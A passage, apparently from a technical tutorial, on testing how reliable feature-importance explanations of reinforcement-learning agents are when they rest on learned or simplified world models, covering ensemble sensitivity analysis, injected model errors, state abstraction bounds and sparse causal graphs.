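The method still needs the right distribution of states. Beechey and Şimşek choose the matching states from recorded experience with the policy. With many features, or with continuous ones such as speed, few recorded states will match exactly, and sometimes the only match may be the state being explained. The calculation would then treat the missing features as known, and their importance would probably be too low. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution to fill such gaps, but that model could also have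 errors.

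## Running a sensitivity analysis

Theoretical bounds on an importance value require a limit on the model's error, which is usually unknown, but a sensitivity analysis doesn't. The analyst changes the learned model in ways consistent with the data, recalculates the importance values, and notes which conclusions change. A feature's rank is unreliable if it depends on the random seed used in training. A rank that stays the same in every version of the model is more trustworthy, but it can still be wrong because all the versions may share the same mistake.

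### The procedure

1. Fix the policy, the importance formula and the states to explain. The states should come from recorded experience with the current policy.
2. Refit the model several times. For each refit, draw whole episodes at random from the training data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Use a new random seed each time.
3. Drop any refit whose held-out error is clearly worse than that of the others. Choose the cutoff before looking at the importance values.
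4. Recompute the importance values in every remaining model, with the same states and the same random numbers.
5. Go back to the original model and inject plausible errors one at a time, such as a weaker link or a missing one.
6. Compare the signs of the values across all these models, then the rankings, then the magnitudes.
7. Retrain the policy in each refitted model and repeat the comparison. This answers a different question.

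The sensitivity analysis starts with the signs of the importance scores because a wrong sign can lead to the opposite of the right advice. Many formulas take absolute values, which discard the sign, so the signed values are worth saving too.

The refitted models form an ensemble, and the spread of their importance values estimates epistemic uncertainty. Many ensembles vary only the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that this randomness caused more variation than drawing a different sample of data across several deep-learning tasks. Varying only the seed therefore captures most, but not all, of the spread.

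Resampling matters most for rare events. If an event occurs in only one of many recorded episodes, each resample has about a 37% chance of leaving that episode out. Some refitted models will be trained on the event and others won't, so an importance value that depends on it will vary between them. If only the seeds changed, every model would be trained on the same single example.

Five models are enough to expose large disagreements. But if one refit in five would reverse the order of two features, there is a 33% chance that none of the five models will show the reversal. The chance is 11% with ten models and 1% with twenty.

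### A five-model example

Suppose that five refits with similar held-out errors give these invented importance values:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

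By mean importance, the features rank A, B, C. However, B ranks above C in only three of the five models, and in model 3 it also ranks above A. Only the ranking of A above C holds in every model.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, recommend reporting only the feature-importance signs and rankings on which all good models agree. Their opening example is a regression problem in which two features matter equally by construction. They trained five neural networks on it, all with small test errors, and four ranked the second feature above the first. Averaging the importances or the ranks gave the same order. The rankings scored 0.87 out of 1 for consistency, which made the false ranking look reliable. The one network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error. Requiring unanimity leaves the two features unranked, which is correct here.

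A report on the invented example could read:

> We compared five environment models, varying the training episodes and the random seed but not the list of features or the policy. Feature A was more important than feature C in all five models. The importance of feature B ranged from 0.06 to 0.60. B ranked above C in three models and above A in one, so its rank is unresolved.

The table of individual values should also be reported, because a mean and standard deviation alone would hide which models disagree. Here, B is at most 0.10 in models 2 and 4 and at least 0.30 in the others. Perhaps those two models lack a link that runs through B. An intervention-response test on that link would show which group of models is closer to the real environment.

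A significance test on the means is a poor substitute because it doesn't measure how often the ranking changes between models. The difference between B and C averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about −0.20 to 0.40. With 100 models and the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.05 to 0.15 and B would be "significantly" more important, but B would still rank below C in roughly a third of the models. The interval describes the average difference over all possible refits, and the real environment may not resemble that average.

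Requiring every model to agree has a drawback too, since a single bad model can rule out a true statement. Laberge and colleagues therefore limit the error a model may have and plot how many statements remain as they relax that limit. In a study of house prices between about \$50,000 and \$500,000, they allowed \$200 of extra error. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a negative effect on the price. They left this out of the explanation because the sign of the effect differed among models within the limit.

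### Searching for a model that disagrees

Refitting samples some of the accurate models, but it may miss the ones that would change the conclusion. For linear models, Laberge and colleagues calculate the whole range of importance values among models within the error limit. In the simplest case, two features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. It follows from their formula that a coefficient can move from its best-fitting value by up to

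$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{1-\rho^2}}$$

before the mean squared error rises by more than $e$. For $e = 0.01$, this is 0.10 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.71 if their correlation is 0.99. For the greenhouse's heater and fan, which always ran at the same setting, there is no limit at all.

An ensemble could easily fail to reveal this problem. Many training methods tend to produce small weights, so every refit might divide the credit equally between heater and fan. The five models would then give almost the same division, even though the data don't support it.

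Laberge and colleagues provide exact calculations for some kinds of model, including random forests, but not for neural networks. One could train a neural world model twice, once with a loss term that rewards high importance for a chosen feature and once with a term that rewards low importance. If both versions predict held-out data about as well as the original model, the data don't determine that feature's importance. This is a suggestion, not an established method for world models.

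### Injecting errors

Refits show how the importance values respond to errors that arise by chance. Injecting errors can also show the effect of mistakes that all the refits might share. Good errors to inject are a missing or reversed link, a wrong slope, a wrong constant, and wrong state frequencies in the average. Each error should be a realistic size, which for a slope can be estimated roughly from the spread among the refits or the result of an intervention-response test.

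Finding the smallest error that changes the conclusion is often more useful than testing one fixed error size. Suppose the model has learned a decay factor of 0.90 for feature 1 in the earlier rollout example with two decaying features. Five steps ahead, feature 2 is more important unless the true factor for feature 1 is above 0.954. Ten steps ahead, the ranking reverses at 0.937. If the refits give factors between 0.87 and 0.94, the five-step ranking holds across the whole range, but the ten-step ranking reverses near the top of it.

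Testing one error at a time shows which error distorted the explanation, but it can miss errors that matter only in combination. For example, if a feature can trigger an action through either of two routes, deleting one route from the model doesn't change the feature's importance, but deleting both reduces it to zero. After testing single errors, it helps to test a few pairs that affect the same feature.

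Researchers can also inject errors to test the analysis itself. Li and colleagues knew where they had placed the blackouts in Pong, so they could tell whether their method found the two that mattered. Someone with a simulator can test an analysis of importance values the same way, by damaging a copy of it in a known place and checking that the analysis flags the affected feature.

### Perturbation size, sampling noise and model error

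Importance values also vary for reasons unrelated to the learned model. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the input, changing the model and changing the settings of the explanation method. The perturbation size $\delta$ is one of those settings. Random sampling adds further variation, and an analysis that changes everything at once cannot separate these effects.

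Wang and colleagues tested different values of $\delta$ on four tasks:

| Task | Effect of a larger $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| One-step example | The causal importance of $S_1$ rises linearly, while its saliency stays constant |
| Collision avoidance | Importance is above zero at more time steps, but its peak is lower |
| Lunar lander | The values and the exact shape of the curves vary slightly, and the general trend stays the same |
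| Blackjack | The values change much more, but the curves have a similar general shape |

The collision-avoidance result follows from the formula. The car either accelerates fully or brakes fully, so once a perturbation flips the action, a larger one cannot change it further. Doubling $\delta$ then halves the importance. In blackjack, the smallest change to a hand is one point out of at most 21, so even the smallest perturbation is large relative to the range.

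Wang and colleagues warn against comparing values calculated with different $\delta$. If a comparison is necessary, they suggest dividing all the values by the highest one across features and time steps. They give their own setting as 0.1 of a feature's range in one place and 0.01 in another. For a policy like the car's, that difference would change the peak tenfold, so any published importance value should come with its $\delta$.

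None of these analyses tests for model error, because each uses the same fitted equations. In the one-step example, the correct model gives $S_1$ an importance of 5.96 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 6.68 for $\delta = 0.1$. The model without the link from $S_1$ to $S_2$ gives exactly 1 for every $\delta$. Stability across values of $\delta$ is therefore no better evidence that a model is correct than stability across states is.

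Sampling noise comes from averaging over a limited number of states or rollouts. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured this noise for SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values by filling in missing features from a set of background states. On six simulated control tasks, they compared results using 1 to 100 background states with results using 1,000.

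With randomly chosen background states, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of states. Using the centres of clusters of similar states instead gave smaller errors. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error estimated from fitted curves was about 0.05 for 100 random states and 0.014 for 100 cluster centres, in units of the standard deviation of the actions. Even with five background states, the error was well below the normal variation in the SHAP values. The calculation used the policy and states from the simulator, so it does not show how errors in a learned model affect the explanations.

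To separate sampling noise from model error, repeat the importance calculation several times within each model, using new random samples. If each model's value is an average of $R$ repeats, then

$$\text{variance between models} \approx \text{variance from model differences} + \frac{\text{variance between repeats}}{R}$$

Suppose each value in the five-model example came from one calculation, and repeated calculations with the same model have a standard deviation of 0.015. That variation would account for nearly all of C's standard deviation of 0.016 across the five models, but hardly any of B's 0.23. More samples per model would make C's value more precise, but they wouldn't settle B's rank.

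### Retraining the policy

Holding the policy fixed shows how uncertainty about the environment affects the explanation of one particular agent. Retraining the policy in each model produces several different agents, and the spread in their explanations shows how much the explanation would change if someone learned a new model and trained in it again. Retraining is useful for judging a training method, but less so for explaining a robot already in use.

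The sliding robot example shows why the two analyses should be reported separately. Suppose three refits give friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and the robot in use was trained with 0.5. The table gives the importance of speed at 2 m/s, again as a slope, in metres for each extra metre per second.

| Friction in the model | Braking distance chosen, fixed policy | Braking distance chosen, retrained policy | Predicted overshoot, fixed policy | Predicted overshoot, retrained policy |
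|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

For the braking distance, the fixed policy gives the same value under all three models because the formula doesn't use the model, while the retrained policies give different values. For the predicted overshoot, retraining removes the differences between models. Each retrained policy stops perfectly in the model it was trained in, so speed appears to have no effect on the overshoot in any of the three. This result is an artefact of training and evaluating each policy in the same model, which running each policy in the other two models would reveal.

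Policies can also differ when nothing about the environment has changed. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studies the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models that rely on different features. The researchers trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Only the seed varied between training runs. They worked out every possible course of events and confirmed that 82 of the policies behaved identically.

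The saliency rankings of these 82 policies still differed. Among the policies that the paper lists, fuel ranked second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth. Some of these differences may not matter, because the rankings include states that the policies never reach. But the policies did behave differently when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five policies that had always completed five jobs and tested them on seven. Two always failed, one always succeeded, and the other two succeeded 18% and 94% of the time.

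A difference between two retrained policies may come from their seeds rather than from the environment models they trained in. Training several policies with different seeds in each model can separate the two effects.

Gross and colleagues varied policies rather than environment models, and no published experiment appears to measure how much importance values vary among equally accurate dynamics models. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* comes fairly close, with a CartPole model that explains 99.9% of the variance in its predictions, but its stability test compares similar states rather than refitted models.

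### Why agreement is not proof

As Zidan and colleagues explain, strong disagreement among the models in an ensemble suggests that they are extrapolating beyond their data, and an exploration method called Plan2Explore deliberately sends the agent to states where the models disagree. The same idea could help decide which data to collect for an explanation. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because refitted models have a lot in common.

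Refits usually use the same list of variables, so if a hidden variable creates a false link between two features, every refit will learn that link. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) similarly argues that when a robot world model's inputs don't reveal some quantity, the model can only treat it as random noise, even if a better sensor could measure it. The missing quantity therefore doesn't cause an ensemble of such models to disagree.

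*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the range of importance values to allow for hidden variables in supervised learning. The user has to assume how accurate a model could be if it ignored the hidden variable, and how much the importance could differ between groups with different hidden values. The method then finds the lowest and highest importance among all models that meet these assumptions, and widens the range to allow for limited data. In tests on four datasets with an artificially hidden variable, the full method's ranges contained the true importance at least as often as intended. Without the corrections, the ranges could miss it far more often.

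They also applied it to predicting whether people would repay a line of credit. One feature, a risk score from outside agencies, was important in every nearly optimal model, so it would have counted as essential in an ordinary sensitivity analysis. The best model was 71% accurate, but one that didn't use the score at all reached 68%. The score is therefore important given the recorded features, but might not be if the bank also knew, say, the applicant's income. The method works for classification with simple models, and nobody seems to have adapted it to world models.

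Refits can also share a bias from the training method. *Position* (2025) shows an ensemble that is wrong in one region because regularisation, which favours simpler functions, smooths away part of the true function. All the members make nearly the same error, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty there is low. Resampling the data does not solve this, because models trained on resampled data are normally regularised too.

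Finally, all the refits have the same gaps in their data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared five versions of a world model that differed only in their seeds. Disagreement between the versions correlated with prediction error at 0.678 in situations typical of the task, but at only 0.027 under random actions. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a situation was to the training data gave a better overall guide to the error. The weak correlation under random actions is a serious limitation for outcome values, which depend on rarely taken actions.

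Ensemble disagreement is an even less reliable sign of model error in long rollouts. *Nothing to Disagree About* describes earlier work in which the rollouts of recurrent world models tended to drift towards familiar latent states. Disagreement fell as they drifted, although the predictions were moving further from the truth. Importance values from a long rollout may therefore agree across the ensemble only because the models have drifted to the same wrong states.

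*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that sometimes no analysis of recorded episodes can determine how much of an agent's poor performance comes from its world model and how much from its method of choosing actions. In the paper's example, the two possible answers produce the same episodes, so no method of analyzing them can do better than a coin flip. The world model can be perfect for everything the agent does and wrong only about actions the agent has never tried, so trying those actions can provide the missing information.

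### Masking features in the real environment

Masking a feature and measuring the agent's return is one way to test the feature's importance value. Engelhardt and colleagues replaced each feature in their six tasks with its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and compared the return with the feature's SHAP importance for the agent's actions. If more important features matter more for performance, masking them should reduce the return more, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

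| Task | Correlation between importance and return after masking |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Walker | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

The importance values predicted the effect of masking a feature well on the two simplest tasks and roughly on the next three. They failed to predict it on Hopper, where masking any single feature caused almost the same collapse in return. Engelhardt and colleagues noticed that when masking an apparently unimportant feature ruined the return, the robot had typically fallen over or left the range of states the simulator allows. They suggest that SHAP works less well for unstable robots, where a small change in the action can be catastrophic.

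They then retrained the Hopper agent from scratch, leaving out a different feature each time. Most of the new agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. So for most features, the original agent performed badly without the feature even though the task did not require it. Retraining measures how much the task depends on a feature, whereas masking measures only how much a particular agent does.

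Masking several features together often ruined performance even when masking each one alone did little harm, so one cannot add up the separate effects. On Swimmer, hiding the angle of the front tip led to either very good or very bad episodes, depending on whether the agent in effect guessed the right side. The average return describes neither kind of episode, so the individual returns are worth plotting.

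This study used no learned environment model, so model error cannot explain the weak correlations. They are weak partly because SHAP explained the actions, while masking measured the outcome. A better way to test a learned model would be to mask the feature in both the model and the real environment. If the model predicts that hiding a speed reading will lower the return by 5 points, and hiding it in the real environment lowers the return by 40, then the model is wrong about something that matters for that feature's outcome value.

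The real trials also need enough episodes. The Ant agent's return had a standard deviation of 810, so with 100 episodes each for the masked and unmasked agents, a difference of less than about 230 could be due to chance. Replacing a masked feature with values from similar recorded states, instead of its average, creates fewer impossible states.

### When only recorded data exist

Sometimes nobody can run the agent at all, for example when the data come from past medical treatment. In *A Feature Analysis Tool for Batch RL Datasets*, Xu and Chen (2021) fit an ensemble of world models to a recorded dataset and intervene on the models instead. They calculate two numbers for each feature:

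- Reward importance is the change in the predicted reward when the feature's average replaces its actual values.
- State sensitivity is the change in the feature's predicted next value after randomly shuffling the actions. It shows whether the agent can influence the feature.

A statistical test across the ensemble compares the results with those from an artificial environment in which nothing affects anything. If a feature matters for reward but actions don't affect it, Xu and Chen recommend checking for a hidden variable. If no feature matters for reward, the dataset may not be suitable for reinforcement learning.

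In tests on seven small environments with known causes, the tool correctly identified whether actions affected the reward, whether they affected the features, and which feature determined the reward. It failed when a hidden variable affected both the features and the reward. The models then treated the features as causes of the reward, and the results looked the same as for a real causal link. The statistical test cannot detect this error, because every model in the ensemble learns the same correlation.

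The tool also worked on a simulated system that distributes jobs among servers, but not on a two-legged walking robot. The robot's dataset came from random actions, and neither rewards nor transitions seemed to depend much on any feature or action. That cannot be true of the task, because it rewards the robot for moving forward. A robot that moves its joints at random hardly ever walks, so the data contained little evidence of what walking requires. Xu and Chen conclude that the policy that collected the data strongly biases the learned model in complex environments.

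When a feature's importance is near zero, a simulation can help show whether the data could have revealed an effect. The analyst adds a link of known strength to the fitted model, such as an effect of workers on income in the StarCraft task, and treats the altered model as the real environment. The analyst then runs the original data-collection policy in it to generate a dataset of the same size, fits a new model to that dataset, and recalculates the importance values. If the added link does not appear in the new model, the original data were probably too limited to show whether the link exists, and the report should list that feature's importance as unknown instead of zero.

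## Judging whether a simplified model is good enough

Researchers introduce some model errors on purpose, because a simpler model is easier to learn, plan with and read. Whether such a model is good enough for computing importance values depends on what it leaves out and on the question being asked. Even if an agent is guaranteed to earn nearly as much reward with the simpler model, the importance values may still be too inaccurate.

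### Ways to simplify a model

A state abstraction treats groups of states as one. Dropping a feature is one kind of state abstraction, because it merges all the states that differ only in that feature. Other abstractions combine features. If a model records only the sum of two stock levels, the predicted return still has a slope with respect to each level, but the two slopes are always equal.

Removing a causal link keeps both features in the model but loses the effects that ran through the link.

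A model can also treat random outcomes as certain, usually by keeping only the most likely one. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −100 for falling into a hole. If it falls in 10% of the time when it walks past the hole, its expected return on that route is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, compared with 10 on a route away from the hole. The most likely outcome on both routes is success, so the deterministic model predicts a return of 10 for both and gives the hole's position an importance of 0.

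A value-equivalent model keeps only what it needs to predict value. For a chosen set of policies and value functions $v$, its one-step predictions of value must be correct:

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

MuZero follows a similar idea, since its model learns to predict rewards, values and actions instead of future observations.

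Suppose a model of the gridworld wrongly predicts that going North from the bottom-left square leads to the top-right square instead of the top-left. Both top squares are worth 9, so the predicted return is still 8, and the model is value-equivalent for the policy of always going North. Importance values for the predicted return are correct if the states used for averaging come from real experience, but they can be wrong if the states come from the model's rollouts, which visit the right-hand column too often.

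| Simplification | What it can still answer | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a feature | How well the remaining features predict the return in similar data | Anything about the dropped feature, and the effect of changing a feature correlated with it |
| Merge states | How differences between groups affect the return | Differences within a group |
| Remove causal links | A feature's direct effect | Its effect through other features |
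| Make outcomes deterministic | Effects in the typical case | Effects on the chance of a rare outcome |
| Keep only what predicts value | Predicted returns for the chosen policies and rewards | Links between features, and returns under other policies or rewards |

None of these simplifications affects the saliency of an existing policy at real states.

### A bound on the value lost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a limit on how much return an agent loses by planning with merged states. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. They merge two states only if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The merged state's rewards and transitions are a weighted average of those of its members, and the result holds for any weights.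 The agent finds the best policy for the merged states and follows it in the original environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its loss from any starting state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Merging adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and discounting shrinks the later errors. The optimal action values in the merged model are therefore within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the real ones.
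2. The model can overrate one action by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. A single wrong choice therefore costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The agent may make a wrong choice at every step, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Their clearest example is Upworld, a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide where only the top row gives a reward. All the squares in a row have the same $Q^*$ values, so merging each row into one state reduces the 40 states to 10 with no loss.

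The bound is often loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$, no return can exceed 20, yet the bound is 16 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. In a simulated taxi task, Abel and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to about 0.025 with no loss of value. Beyond that, performance fell sharply because the merged states no longer contained the information needed to reach the goal.

Checking this condition requires knowing $Q^*$, which usually means having solved the task already. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions is easier but gives a much weaker guarantee. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is about 1,500, although no return can exceed 20. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) quotes a tighter bound that depends on the number of merged states. With 10 merged states, that bound is 7.6.

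### Why the bound does not protect importance values

In Wang and colleagues' one-step task, with reward $100 \times S_2 + a \times S_1$ and all three variables between −1 and 1, $S_1$ determines every action but hardly affects the return. Merging all the states that differ only in $S_1$ changes the value of any action by at most 2, on a scale 202 wide. After rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01. The task lasts one step, so $\gamma = 0$ and the agent loses at most 2% of the range. (The theorem covers finite numbers of states, so imagine both features rounded to a fine grid.)

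The merged model is excellent by this standard. But it gives $S_1$ an action-based importance of zero, compared with 20 at the state examined earlier. The result would be zero for any agent, because the model contains no $S_1$ to change.

An importance of zero for a feature can be wrong even when merging states that differ only in that feature doesn't lower performance. In Upworld, the column doesn't matter to an agent that always goes up. Suppose instead that a badly trained agent moves right whenever it is in the first column. Being in that column changes this agent's action and delays its reward, but a model without columns cannot represent its policy.

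The proof does bound the error in one kind of importance value, although Abel and colleagues do not discuss this. Its first step shows that the predicted optimal returns are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, so Shapley values for those returns are off by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, provided the state probabilities used for averaging are correct. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is 0.4. It applies only if the agent acts optimally, and it does not cover behaviour values or gradients.

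### An example with a dropped feature

Dropping a feature also changes the importance of the features that remain. Suppose the value of a state is

$$3x_1 + 2x_2$$

and $x_2$ averages $0.8x_1$ in the recorded data. A model fitted without $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a slope of $3 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4.6$. Whether this is the right effect of changing $x_1$ depends on why the two features are correlated.

| Reason for the correlation | Real effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 | Effect in the model without $x_2$ |
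|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Both have a common cause | 3 | 4.6 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 3 | 4.6 |

If $x_1$ is irrigation and $x_2$ is soil moisture, more irrigation raises soil moisture, and 4.6 is the correct total effect. If the weather drives both features, changing $x_1$ alone does not change $x_2$, and the model overstates the effect by more than half. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so testing prediction accuracy cannot distinguish them.

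Even where 4.6 is the correct total effect, it overstates the direct effect, which is 3. In every case, the model also assigns $x_2$ an importance of zero, although raising $x_2$ by 1 would increase the value by at least 2.

Shapley values change as well. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and take a state where both equal 1. Under the conditional approach, $x_1$ has a value of 2.6 and $x_2$ has a value of 2.4 in the full model. In the model without $x_2$, $x_1$ gets the whole prediction of 4.6, so the explanation no longer shows that $x_2$ is nearly as important as $x_1$.

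The slope also depends on the policy that collected the data. If $x_2$ averages only $0.2x_1$ under a new policy, a refitted simplified model would give $x_1$ a slope of 3.4, while the full model would need no change.

### Testing importance values from merged states

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, checked the important features found from merged states against known answers. Their method sorts recorded states by the action the policy takes and then keeps splitting the groups. For a feature with values 0 and 1, it measures importance within a group as

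$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average predicted returns when the feature is 0 or 1, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states with each value. The method splits the states on the most important feature and stops when no feature's importance exceeds a threshold in any group. A feature counts as important for a state if it was used in one of the splits leading to that state's group.

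The test was a simulated production task in which making one item may use up others. With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. Using data from only 10% of the non-terminal states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. With data from 80% of them, accuracy rose to 98.7%. These are good results, but accuracy can be misleadingly high if most features are unimportant in most states.

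Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the order in which the method splits the groups. The formula causes a related weakness. Suppose the return is 10 if two binary features match and 0 if they differ, and all four combinations are equally likely. The average return is 5 for each value of either feature, so both features get an importance of 0. The method will then merge states with very different returns, unless the agent acts differently when the features match than when they differ.

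They also used the merged states to predict the agent's later actions. The predictions were consistently correct when production was deterministic, but when it was random, they became less accurate further into the future. Merged states may therefore be a poor basis for estimating feature importance over a long rollout, even when they identify the features that are important now.

The policies and value functions in this experiment were calculated exactly, so the experiment measures errors due to merged and missing states but does not test a wrong model of the environment.

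### Explaining an agent by changing its model

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* that even an incomplete or approximate model can explain why an agent did not behave as someone expected. Their method looks for a change to the model that would make the agent behave as expected.

In one example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The method removes the walls from the model and retrains the agent, which still makes the detour. It then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained agent drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi needed fuel, which the observer may not have known.

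The method searches for the smallest combination of allowed changes, called transforms, that makes the agent's policy agree with the expected one. The expected policy need not cover every state. The search resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It starts from the original model and always extends the combination with the smallest total change so far.

Retraining an agent for every combination is slow, so Finkelstein and colleagues use shortcuts. One starts each round of training from the policy already learned and first updates the states that the change affects directly. Another tests a group of changes together and skips the individual ones if the group has no effect. This shortcut can miss the best explanation. For example, if removing one wall changes the taxi's behavior but removing all of them does not, the search would skip the test of removing only that wall.

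Tests of the method covered 12 environments, including a slippery frozen lake, the taxi task, puzzles such as Sokoban and the Towers of Hanoi, and two tasks with several agents. The transforms dropped state features, kept only the likely outcome of an action, let the agent choose among possible outcomes, or ignored some of an action's requirements or effects. The search combined up to three transforms.

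Success was the share of states in which the retrained agent acted as expected. The search without shortcuts scored highest, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the version with all the shortcuts. The faster version scored at least 84% in every single-agent environment. In the multi-agent tasks, its score was as much as 10% lower than that of the search without shortcuts.

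The search usually found changes that produced the expected behaviour, but these may not be what the observer had overlooked, since different changes can lead to the same behaviour. The observers were also simulated, with expectations calculated from a model that lacked some information.

The main experiments do not vary the model's accuracy, and the explanations are changes to a model rather than importance values. Still, removing the fuel level and retraining shows whether fuel affects what the agent learns. This resembles retraining the Hopper robot without one of its features more than measuring how an existing policy responds to that feature.

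Model error could easily mislead such a search. Suppose the learned model of the taxi task overestimates how far the taxi can drive on its remaining fuel. An agent trained in that model would drive straight to the passenger even without any changes to the model, so there would be no detour to explain. A sensible first check is to train an agent in the unchanged model and see whether it makes the detour. If it doesn't, the model lacks something that the real behaviour depends on.

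An incomplete model can therefore be enough to explain a surprising action, provided that it reproduces the action and includes the feature responsible.

### Sparse causal graphs

A causal graph with few links is easier to read, but it gives each prediction less information. Yu and colleagues prove that if one graph contains all the links of another and some extra ones, the denser graph's predictions are at least as accurate. If $a$ stands for the true causes in both graphs and $b$ for those only in the denser one, the sparser graph's extra error is

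$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(a,b)\,\|\,f(a)\bigr)\right] \ge 0$$

where $f$ is the predicted distribution and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The theorem assumes perfectly fitted equations. With limited data, a denser graph can do worse because it gives the network more misleading correlations to learn.

Yu and colleagues tested how much sparsity hurts performance by training agents in four environments with their sparse model, with two dense models and with no model. The sparse model's learning curves were very close to those of the dense models. All the model-based agents learned faster than the model-free agent on CartPole and one version of the lunar lander, and they reached higher returns than the model-free agent in the StarCraft task. On the lander with continuous controls, all the agents had similar returns.

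This is good evidence that the sparse model is accurate enough for training, but the conclusion may not extend to explanations, for two reasons. The StarCraft model had no link from workers to money, yet its agents did about as well as those with dense models. Training used short rollouts, of at most 10 steps in StarCraft and 5 elsewhere, which limits the harm a missing link can do.

On the lander with continuous controls, Yu and colleagues also used different graphs for explanation and training. They accepted links at a threshold of 0.05 for the explanation and 0.4 for training, and a lower threshold gives a sparser graph. The learning curves therefore don't show how much performance would be lost by training with the sparser graph.

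#### Links that come and go

Whether a sparse graph is a reasonable simplification depends on how sparse the real dynamics are. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, measured this in eight simulated control tasks. They recorded a million steps per task from trained agents and calculated the exact derivative of each next-state feature with respect to each current one. If a derivative is zero everywhere, there is no link between the two features.

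| Task | State features | Links absent in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm reaching a target | 4 | 18.75% |
| Swimmer | 16 | 11.72% |
| Cheetah and walker | 18 | 5.25% |
| Ball in a cup, CartPole and two finger tasks | 4–8 | 0% |

Half the tasks had no permanently absent links, and the others had few. Many links were absent only some of the time. For example, a finger has no effect on an object it isn't touching, and a cup has little effect on its ball while the string is loose. Which links were absent usually stayed the same for several steps and then changed abruptly.

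A single sparse graph for the whole task may therefore be wrong in the states where a feature matters. Averaging a feature's effect across states causes a similar problem. If a finger touches an object 20% of the time and has an effect of 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, its average effect is 0.2, which describes neither situation. Reporting separate importance values for contact and free movement would be better.

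Pandaram and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next state and found that the networks had far fewer zero derivatives than the real dynamics, even when training included the correct derivatives. A general penalty on the derivatives produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Gradient-based importance scores from such a network will usually be nonzero for a feature that has no effect in the current state.

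The findings are only limited evidence against sparse models. Pandaram and colleagues counted a real derivative as zero only if it was below $10^{-12}$, so many of the links may be far too weak to affect an importance ranking. Yu and colleagues' StarCraft model has only six features, such as the numbers of workers and barracks, and these may well have fewer direct links than the joints of a robot. A graph can safely omit a link if the link's effect, even after several steps, is small compared with the differences between importance values.

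### Learning a model from merged states

Abel and colleagues calculate their merged models from a known environment. Starre and colleagues study an agent that sees only the merged states and must learn a model of them, which is closer to the situation of someone whose data lack a feature.

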